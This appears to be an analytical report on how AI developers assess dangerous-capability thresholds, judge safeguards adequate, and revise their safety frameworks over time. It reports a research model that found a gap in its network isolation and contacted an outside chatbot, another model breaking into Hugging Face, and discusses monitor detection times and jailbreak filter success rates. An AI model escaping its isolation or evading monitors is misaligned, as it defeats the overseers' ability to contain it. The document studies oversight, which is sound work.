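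OpenAI says further laboratory studies may lead it to reverse its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. A new trial would need many more successes than this one to satisfy a reviewer who wants danger ruled out. That would require more participants, easier tasks or more time. But easier tasks would be a worse proxy for making a weapon, and more time would make the tested models even older.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new weapons

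Anthropic has a lower biology threshold for existing weapons and a higher one for new weapons. A trial with novices is little help in judging the higher one, because it concerns well-resourced teams and very rare expertise. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold and, with some uncertainty, that it had not reached the higher one.

An outside review of the public evidence by MCNAIR found that the verdict depended mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from the model. According to the review, Anthropic relied on the model's failure to show strategic judgment, produce expert-level ideas and give well-calibrated technical guidance. The most recent automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was from May.

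Experts can notice things an automated test would miss, such as a plan that sounds impressive but wouldn't work. Their verdicts are harder to reproduce, though, because two biologists may disagree about whether an idea is at expert level. When a session produces nothing useful, it can also be hard to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the biologist asked the wrong questions.

In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it was also below the higher threshold. Mythos is the same model as Fable without some of the biology and cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to organizations that apply for access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the biology verdict but doubted that tests like these would predict a sudden jump in ability.

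His doubt is about what the verdict on Mythos 5.2 implies for the next model, and the verdict itself may still be right. If abilities grow steadily, a developer whose model is comfortably below a threshold has some time to prepare. But if abilities can jump, the next model might be far above the threshold, and the developer would find out only after building it.

Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic applied the same burden of proof in its two biology verdicts, because it didn't state a probability. For existing weapons, doubt was enough for Anthropic to add safeguards, but it put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for new weapons despite acknowledging doubt. The verdicts could be consistent, since the doubt about new weapons may have been much smaller.

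### Asking the staff

Anthropic's AI research threshold is even harder to test, because it concerns whether models could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of progress. No short exercise measures either, so Anthropic has also used surveys of its own staff as evidence about what its models can do.

Employees who work with a model every day know a lot about it, including where it fails on long, messy projects that no benchmark covers. But their assessment depends on what they are asked. A researcher might say that today's model can't replace a junior colleague but could after three months of work on better tools. Someone assessing the model's potential would want the second answer.

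A unanimous survey can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a company asks 20 researchers whether its model could replace a junior colleague, and all 20 say no. If they are a random sample, up to about 14% of similar staff could still believe the model could do so, because even then about 5% of such samples would be unanimous (0.86^20). This margin doesn't account for the researchers being wrong about the model. If they all underestimate it for the same reason, asking more of them won't help.

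Survey results also depend on who answers. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues asked participants how useful AI was. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A company that surveyed only heavy users could get a different answer about the same model from one that surveyed everyone. Employees may also own shares in the company or worry that answering yes would delay their own project, and making the survey anonymous would only partly solve this.

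In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Under its policy, crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and how it had dealt with them. The decision mattered less because Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, having already promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

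When nobody can measure a threshold well, a company can sensibly take cheap precautions without first settling whether its model has crossed the threshold. This works less well for expensive precautions, which a company is unlikely to take for every model.

OpenAI relies more on tests for its own self-improvement threshold. One test uses 41 real bugs from the company's research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's cut-off for High. Anyone at OpenAI could repeat this test and probably get a similar result. But fixing bugs is only part of research, and a model could be excellent at it and still be bad at choosing which experiments to run.

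People still disagree about this threshold. Mowshowitz, who accepted the biology verdict on Mythos 5.2, titled his section on the AI research verdict "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is the clearest case of a developer moving from doubt to a positive finding. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

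OpenAI acted before it had a firmer result. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, the files needed to run a copy. It also began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

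The verdict was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after its other model broke into Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done if Astra had scored lower but the break-in had still happened.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. This score was less impressive than it looked, because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

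OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On a separate set of 22 practice targets modeled on OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded against 10 and Sol against one.

The expert-led tests most closely matched the threshold's wording, which requires a model to work without human help. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The specialists then found that that version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control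 of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

Results from an outside tester, the security company Irregular, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

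A developer that wanted proof of danger could have cited Irregular's findings and kept Astra at High. OpenAI instead declared it Critical on September 1, even though a strict reader might not count two targets as "many". OpenAI's reading seems better, because a success shows that a model can do something, while a failure may only reflect the test's setting and time limit.

The Critical rating changed the terms of Astra's release but did not prevent it. OpenAI released the model to the public on September 3, two days after announcing the rating. In the same announcement, OpenAI had judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned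 the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

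## What counts as adequate mitigation

OpenAI could release Astra two days after rating it Critical because it had judged the model's safeguards sufficient. Safeguards never remove all the risk, so a developer needs a standard for how much protection is enough. According to METR, safety frameworks commonly commit developers to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before "the appropriate mitigations" are in place, which means a company can continue if it considers its own mitigations appropriate.

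### Four developers' standards

The wordings for Meta and Google DeepMind come from their 2025 frameworks, and both companies have since published newer ones.

| Developer | Standard for safeguards | What would show that the developer hadn't met it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A plausible, known route to severe harm that no safeguard sufficiently addresses |
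| Anthropic (advice to the whole industry) | A "strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model | Evidence that people can get around the safeguards reliably and for long periods |
| Meta | They reduce the risk from "high" to "moderate" | The model still gives significant uplift toward a catastrophe with its safeguards on |
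| Google DeepMind | They reduce severe risks to an acceptable level | The company's own governance body rejects the argument that they do |

OpenAI starts by listing the plausible ways a model could lead to severe harm. It chooses how to measure each safeguard and where to set the cut-off. To show that it has dealt with malicious users, it can claim that they can't get the model to help, that monitors will stop them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. One well-supported claim is enough for each way the model could lead to harm.

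An outsider who found a reliable jailbreak would refute the claim that users can't get help, but OpenAI could still rely on its monitors. This makes sense, since a bank with a weak door and an excellent alarm may be safe enough. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to demonstrate a failure, because most of the evidence about the monitors is inside the company. OpenAI's framework calls for monitors to stop misuse before it reaches "an unacceptable scale of harm" and within "an acceptable time frame", but it doesn't define either phrase.

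OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines adequate mitigation circularly. In it, OpenAI promises to release a model only if the residual risk is within "acceptable levels", and it judges residual risk in light of whether the safeguards are sufficient. But it considers safeguards sufficient if they bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and these definitions don't give a number for that level.

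Anthropic has two standards. It recommends the "strong argument" standard for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone. For existing biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic itself promises to keep up its ASL-3 protections, including filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which it developed to block dangerous questions and answers. Testers could check this promise by running the same attacks against the old and new filters.

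The promise is therefore more exact than the recommendation but less informative about danger, because filters as good as the first ones might not be enough for a much more capable model or against more experienced attackers. Anthropic also expects to meet the recommendation for existing weapons but doesn't guarantee it.

Meta's standard invites testers to measure uplift again with the safeguards on, much as OpenAI once did. In February 2025, OpenAI told governments that it would continue developing only models that scored "high" or below after mitigation. Two months later, it stopped repeating capability tests on the protected model, calling the practice "flawed". This was probably because a model that refuses every test question scores close to zero, even if a simple trick would restore its full ability. Meta's standard avoids this problem only if testers also try such tricks.

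OpenAI's framework had no safeguards standard for models rated Critical, and it required the company to halt further development until it had specified one. OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary in the same announcement that gave Astra its rating. OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, since it had paused work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. But outsiders had no written Critical standard in the framework to check the verdict against.

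### In place, tested, safe enough or no worse than others

Developers can mean any of four things when they call a safeguard adequate: it is in place, it has passed a test, it keeps the remaining risk below a stated level, or it keeps that risk low relative to something else, such as the risk from rivals' models or the benefits of release.

A hypothetical company expects 200 people a year to make a serious attempt to build a biological weapon with its model. If the model helped, each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Without safeguards, the company should expect 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. The company installs a filter that is required to stop at least 90% of the people who play attackers in a test, and the filter stops 95%.

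The filter is in place and passed its test. But if it works as well on real attackers as it did in the test, ten of them will still get through each year, making the chance of an attack about 1% a year. If the company had promised to keep that chance to no more than 0.1%, the risk would be about ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the filter would have to stop 99.5% of attackers, so that only one got through each year.

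The 90% pass mark was unrelated to how much risk the company was willing to accept. A company that states a limit on risk can derive a pass mark from it by roughly estimating how many attackers there are and how likely each is to succeed. Without a stated limit, it can skip those estimates and stop once the filter passes.

The same filter could look more than adequate if a rival offered an equally capable model without one, because the company could point out that its own model was far safer. The company could also argue that its model would save more lives through medical research than it put at risk. Anthropic requires its risk reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it has no rule for weighing one against the other. The people who benefit also may not be the people who would die in an attack.

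One verdict can combine several of these meanings. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's abilities, the possible harm, how well the safeguards work and the baseline risk from other companies' models. Two reviewers could disagree about the same safeguards because they gave the baseline risk different weights, and readers of a published verdict of "sufficient" couldn't tell which weight the group had used.

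Even under the simplest definition of "adequate," it takes some checking to tell whether a mitigation qualifies. Anthropic's bioweapons filters worked, but they were off for the 133 million exchanges with contractors that the company disclosed in August.

### What developers can measure

OpenAI's framework suggests several useful measurements: how many harmful requests the monitors catch, how much success attackers have with given resources, how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a banned user can open unnoticed. OpenAI presents these as examples and gives no cut-offs for them.

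#### Missed attacks and false alarms

Everyday refusal scores measure the model's own behavior. A filter is a separate system, so it needs its own miss rate. Anthropic published one for its early Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power.

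A miss rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a filter that blocked every message would have a miss rate of zero. Suppose a service handles 100 million messages a day and one in a million is dangerous. A monitor that catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous messages and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged messages would be dangerous.

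Even with the same 95% catch rate, whether this monitor is adequate depends on how flagged messages are handled. If the system blocks them all, 100,000 legitimate requests fail each day. If people review them first, the company needs a very large team, or a second automated check that could also make mistakes.

#### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Skilled attackers can eventually get past many safeguards, so reporting only whether anyone succeeded isn't very informative. A filter that an amateur can defeat in ten minutes gives much less protection than one that takes an expert several weeks. OpenAI's suggested measure of success for given resources would distinguish the two filters, provided the company reported the testers' skill, time and budget.

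Anthropic recommends that safeguards be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent", which takes into account the effort needed to get around them. Safeguards would still meet this standard after a single successful attack. That is sensible because making a weapon would probably take many exchanges with the model. But two reviewers could disagree about whether a method that works half the time, or stops working after a week, is reliable and sustained.

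Testers may also be less persistent than real attackers. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic has set the unusually concrete goal of making its internal team better at finding possible jailbreaks than all participants combined in its established bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders who report weaknesses. If the internal team found fewer problems than the outsiders, Anthropic would know its own tests overstated the safeguards' strength.

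#### Protection against theft

Security has the most developed shared scale. In a 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should be likely to stop. Level 3 corresponds to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and level 4 to about a hundred people with a year and up to $10 million. These definitions are much more specific than xAI's "motivated non-state actor", though level 4 is hard to test directly because testers would need to hire about a hundred people for a year.

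Anthropic recommends that the industry use security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 once models can help a well-funded team develop new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models at that threshold, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more kinds of misuse. It could therefore follow its own plan exactly and still fall short of what it recommends for the industry. The difference hasn't mattered so far, because Anthropic judges that its models are below the threshold.

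#### How long it takes to notice and stop a problem

OpenAI has published figures on how quickly it detects and stops worrying activity by its models. Constantin reported in August that the company's new monitoring aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of such activity. On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

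The monitoring met its 30-minute target, but the job ran for more than two hours after the alert. An alert is meant to let someone stop the model, so the risk depends on the whole delay from the first bad action to the moment the model stops.

OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a faster stop helps only if someone gives the order promptly. OpenAI also says that its monitoring now halts a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. If both systems worked as described and detection again took 15 minutes, a model that reached the internet would be stopped after a little over 15 minutes instead of more than two hours.

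Fifteen minutes may still be a long time for an AI system. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem, and a group that size does 2,500 agent-hours of work in fifteen minutes. A detection time that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for thousands working in parallel, so a fixed limit in minutes wouldn't fully define "an acceptable time frame" either.

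### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A developer may lower its standard because a competitor has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows this if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

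These conditions are substantial, but OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, where the framework doesn't require a public acknowledgment. In principle, the Safety Advisory Group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without treating this as a formal adjustment.

Anthropic's 2024 policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. A footnote made an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

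Anthropic's current policy replaces this exception with commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
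- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.

In a third case, where a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the situation that seems most likely to cause trouble, in which several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, so neither applies when the situation is uncertain. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this does not commit it to doing so.

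#### Whether one company's restraint helps

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This situation hasn't yet arisen.

The strength of this defense depends on how many dangerous users would switch to another model. In the earlier example, the filter blocks 190 of 200 attackers. If all 190 switch to an equally capable model with no filter, the expected number of attacks stays at 0.2 a year. If only 60% of them switch, 114 people do so and 76 give up. Including the ten who got past the filter, 124 people then have a working model. The expected number of attacks falls by 38%, so the filter is well worth having even though an unfiltered model is available.

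Critics can reply that standards may fall together. Each company could lower its safeguards to just above those of its weakest rival and truthfully claim to be more careful than that rival. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase should prevent this when attackers don't easily switch to another company's model. But OpenAI itself judges whether an increase is meaningful, and it sets no numerical threshold.

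Weakened safeguards can also outlast the reason for weakening them. If regulators forced the careless company to add proper filters, attackers would lose their easy alternative, and the other companies' weaker safeguards would start to matter. OpenAI's clause doesn't require OpenAI to return its safeguards to their earlier level.

Anthropic has added some checks on this kind of reasoning. If it concludes that the industry's risk is high and relies partly on its own contribution being small, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The extra disclosures don't apply when Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be low, so they depend on another judgment that the company makes itself.

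OpenAI has also proposed that developers adopt common rules and show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of ability. This would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, the proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

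### Safety cases

Safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to develop for large training runs, are a way to assess safeguards together instead of one at a time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. For example, an engineer might start with the claim that a bridge is safe for heavy trucks, divide it into claims about the steel, foundations and wind, and give evidence for each.

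In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback. It wants this documentation to become as thorough as a safety case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended evidence-based safety arguments to the whole path from training to release. A model must now pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to 日本時事新聞.

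Each review has to assess safeguards for a different setting, because those that are adequate in research may be inadequate once staff begin to use the same model in their work. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it says it can't yet depend on a model's good behavior alone. When staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behavior, filters and monitoring.

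#### What a written argument adds

OpenAI calls its approach defense in depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another should prevent or limit the harm. A safety case can expose the assumption this depends on. Suppose the company in the earlier example adds a monitor that catches 90% of the attackers who get past its filter. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 0.5% of attackers, or one person a year, get past both, and the company just meets its limit of 0.1%.

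But a trick that fools the filter may also fool the monitor. If it always does, ten people a year still get through and the risk remains ten times the limit. The same two test results can therefore be consistent with adequate or inadequate mitigation, depending on whether the safeguards fail independently. If a safety case had to state that they do and give evidence for it, reviewers would know to check that assumption. They might miss it in a report that only listed the filter's and the monitor's scores.

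Safety cases also make it easier to see exactly where people disagree. A reviewer can accept the evidence about the filter but reject the estimate of how many attackers there are, and the developer then knows what to investigate. This is much harder when the developer gives only an overall rating such as "sufficient" or "moderate".

#### Who accepts the argument

A safety case still has to show that a system is *acceptably* safe, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one year at a time, and can decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse the final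 decision.

The dissenting reports and vetoes that OpenAI has introduced for training runs should catch more weak arguments. But the people with vetoes work for OpenAI too, and having a veto doesn't set in advance how strong an argument has to be.

In the nuclear industry, an operator typically has to convince a regulator that can refuse permission. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support a third-party ecosystem and consider using safety cases to check whether developers comply with future regulation. Anthropic agrees that outside bodies should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its safeguards and monitoring, but examining the evidence does not by itself give them the authority to reject the argument.

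Independent reviewers wouldn't remove all the looseness in the criteria. *Safety Cases*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but it also lists open questions about how to construct them. Engineers can draw on decades of evidence about how steel fails, but OpenAI points out that AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, so evidence from the last model may not apply to the next.

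A safety case requires a developer to state its assumptions, which a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk does not. But it does less to define how much risk is acceptable. If the developer hasn't set a limit beforehand, two reviewers can accept the whole argument, including its estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an attack, and still disagree about whether to release the model.

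## Changing the criteria over time

A developer can set a limit before testing a model and still change it before the result matters. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Some of these revisions fixed criteria that worked badly, but a company can also describe a lower standard as an improvement.

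### Telling a correction from a lowered bar

If a school lowers its pass mark from 60 to 50 before an exam because teachers have found the new paper harder than last year's, the change is probably a correction. If it lowers the mark after learning that the headteacher's son scored 55, other parents will suspect favoritism. The later change could still be justified, for instance if someone found a misprinted question, but the school should then be able to identify the question.

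Readers can ask similar questions about a revision to a safety framework: when the developer made it, whether the developer gave a reason that other people can check, and whether the old text would have led to a different verdict on a real model. A revision is most suspect if it came after the developer learned the relevant results, has no checkable reason and turns a failure into a pass.

Timing is the least reliable of these tests. A developer whose models improve steadily can foresee which requirement will cause trouble and remove it a year early. A late change can also be innocent, because testers often discover a criterion is bad only when they apply it to a real model. Comparing the verdicts under the old and new criteria is more informative, but it requires the old text. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by keeping earlier versions online, several with the changes marked.

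Anthropic has adopted a similar principle for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals introduced in 2026. It says it will try not to make the goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2024, Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it took effect. Since version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no chance to object beforehand.

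### Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. The new version relaxed several of the requirements the company had missed.

| Requirement in version 1.0 | What Anthropic had done | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test every three months for the effects of improvements made after training | Finished its latest tests three days late | Every six months |
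| Leave a safety margin large enough for a sixfold scaleup | Ran tests in one area that weren't designed to establish the margin | Informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the model |
| Use a set of placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Replaced the tasks without updating the policy | No prespecified tests, but an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold |

Anthropic made these changes after the shortfalls, and its compliance was worse under the old text. According to its changelog, the three-month interval had led teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a margin should be. Being three days late hardly matters, but the margin matters more because without one a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of testing. Anthropic considered this risk minimal at the time but acknowledged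 that it might need numerical predictions later.

Version 2.0 also changed the requirements for models that were good at working by themselves. Under version 1.0, a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if it succeeded on at least half of a range of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that only required Anthropic to test the model further.

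But the old threshold was less exact than it looked. In the comments on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), the post's author and an Anthropic employee disagreed about whether the threshold referred to five listed tasks or to a wider range of similar ones. The author had accused Anthropic of misdescribing its threshold, but withdrew the accusation after another reader went through the wording. Five tasks were also too few to measure a 50% success rate, because a model that succeeds on half of all such tasks has an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five.

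SaferAI, which later scored twelve companies' frameworks, criticized version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as weaker and vaguer than the original. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* checked the claim point by point and partly agreed. It found that the threshold for AI research was much higher and the requirements for safeguards on released models were weaker, but the requirements for protection against theft were not. It also found the new version vaguer overall, although the old one hadn't been precise either. Another reader thought the new version was clearer on the most important point because it specified which attackers the company had to stop, while the old one only referred to groups such as "non-state actors".

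SaferAI was right that Anthropic had given up specific promises, but that doesn't mean the company should have kept them. The commentary's author eventually came to believe that promising particular safeguards in advance would waste effort, since nobody yet knew which would work best. The author added that a strong version of the flexible approach needs outside auditing. Version 2.0 left the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

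### The footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated May 14, 2025, changed a single footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees secretly working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic had to meet this standard later that month, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

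Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The few employees who might be able to steal a model therefore didn't change the risk much, it argued. The reason is plausible, and security experts can assess it. But Anthropic didn't cite any new discovery, and it could have made the same argument when it wrote the stricter footnote.

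In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and led the work on version 3, discusses how people interpreted the company's security standard. Some believed Anthropic was trying to guard against even technically skilled employees with authorized access to the model's weights, which Karnofsky thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others understood the standard to be lower, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard.

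Under the old footnote, a reviewer could therefore have concluded that Anthropic wasn't ready. Of all Anthropic's revisions, this one looks most like weakening a requirement that was about to apply. Anthropic's security may still have been adequate for the danger it faced, but the company could have kept the old footnote, activated the safeguards and reported that it met every requirement except the one on insiders.

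Six weeks earlier, in version 2.1, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed a model at the current one. That commitment would soon have required tests for ASL-4, when Anthropic developed its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

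### Version 3 and the argument over it

Version 2.2 still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include security at RAND's level 4. The company said it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them, whereas now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

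The change didn't affect the assessment of any model Anthropic had at the time, because the company judged that none had reached the thresholds for the stronger safeguards. If a later model reached one before those safeguards were ready, the old text required Anthropic to pause, unless it used its exception for cases where competitors were careless. The new text lets it continue with protections similar to the ones it already has.

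Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models from government-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Version 3.0 therefore removed a requirement that Anthropic expected not to meet, though it did so openly and some time in advance.

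Karnofsky regards the earlier policy as a first attempt with design flaws. He thinks a good safety goal is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, which took work from many teams with other priorities. But the security goals for the next level were so far out of reach that they no longer guided anyone's work. He compares this to a 5K, which he would run faster if he aimed for a personal best than if he aimed for a world record.

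Karnofsky also argues that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

A harsh consequence can distort a verdict even if the assessors are honest, because a response that does more harm needs stronger evidence to justify it. A filter with few drawbacks may be worth adding at a 1% chance of danger, but if an unnecessary pause would do as much harm as a missed danger, the chance has to exceed 50% to justify pausing. A pause also mostly hurts the company, while a catastrophe mostly hurts the public, so the company may want even stronger evidence before it acts.

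A company that must pause when a model fails its safety criteria has a reason to loosen them. Removing the pause reduces this pressure and may make the company's assessments more honest, but it also removes a protection, and someone else then has to act on any danger the company finds. Karnofsky accepts something close to this. He doesn't think either version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies.

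GovAI initially disliked version 3.0, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. It became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but planned to use the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. GovAI preferred a third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and become more transparent.

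GovAI still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. It also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. It found no explanation for why Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, so at least part of the revision lacks a checkable reason.

Mowshowitz treats the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made the promise. GovAI reports that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Karnofsky says the company is responsible for that impression, but he objects to treating every loosening of a rule as dishonorable, because that makes people afraid to admit a rule isn't working.

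GovAI is right that an honest, weaker policy is better than a strong one the company would ignore. But the revision was more than a correction, because Anthropic openly lowered its standards. If Karnofsky's argument is right, Anthropic's verdicts should have become less favorable since the consequences became milder. Anthropic did downgrade its February verdict in its August risk report, but its models had also become more capable by then.

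### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI research more often than any other. The table shows the versions that changed it.

| Version | What a model had to do |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or fit two years of average 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same, but as two separate thresholds |
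| 3.0, February 2026 | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double progress compared with the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but progress must also be double the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models |

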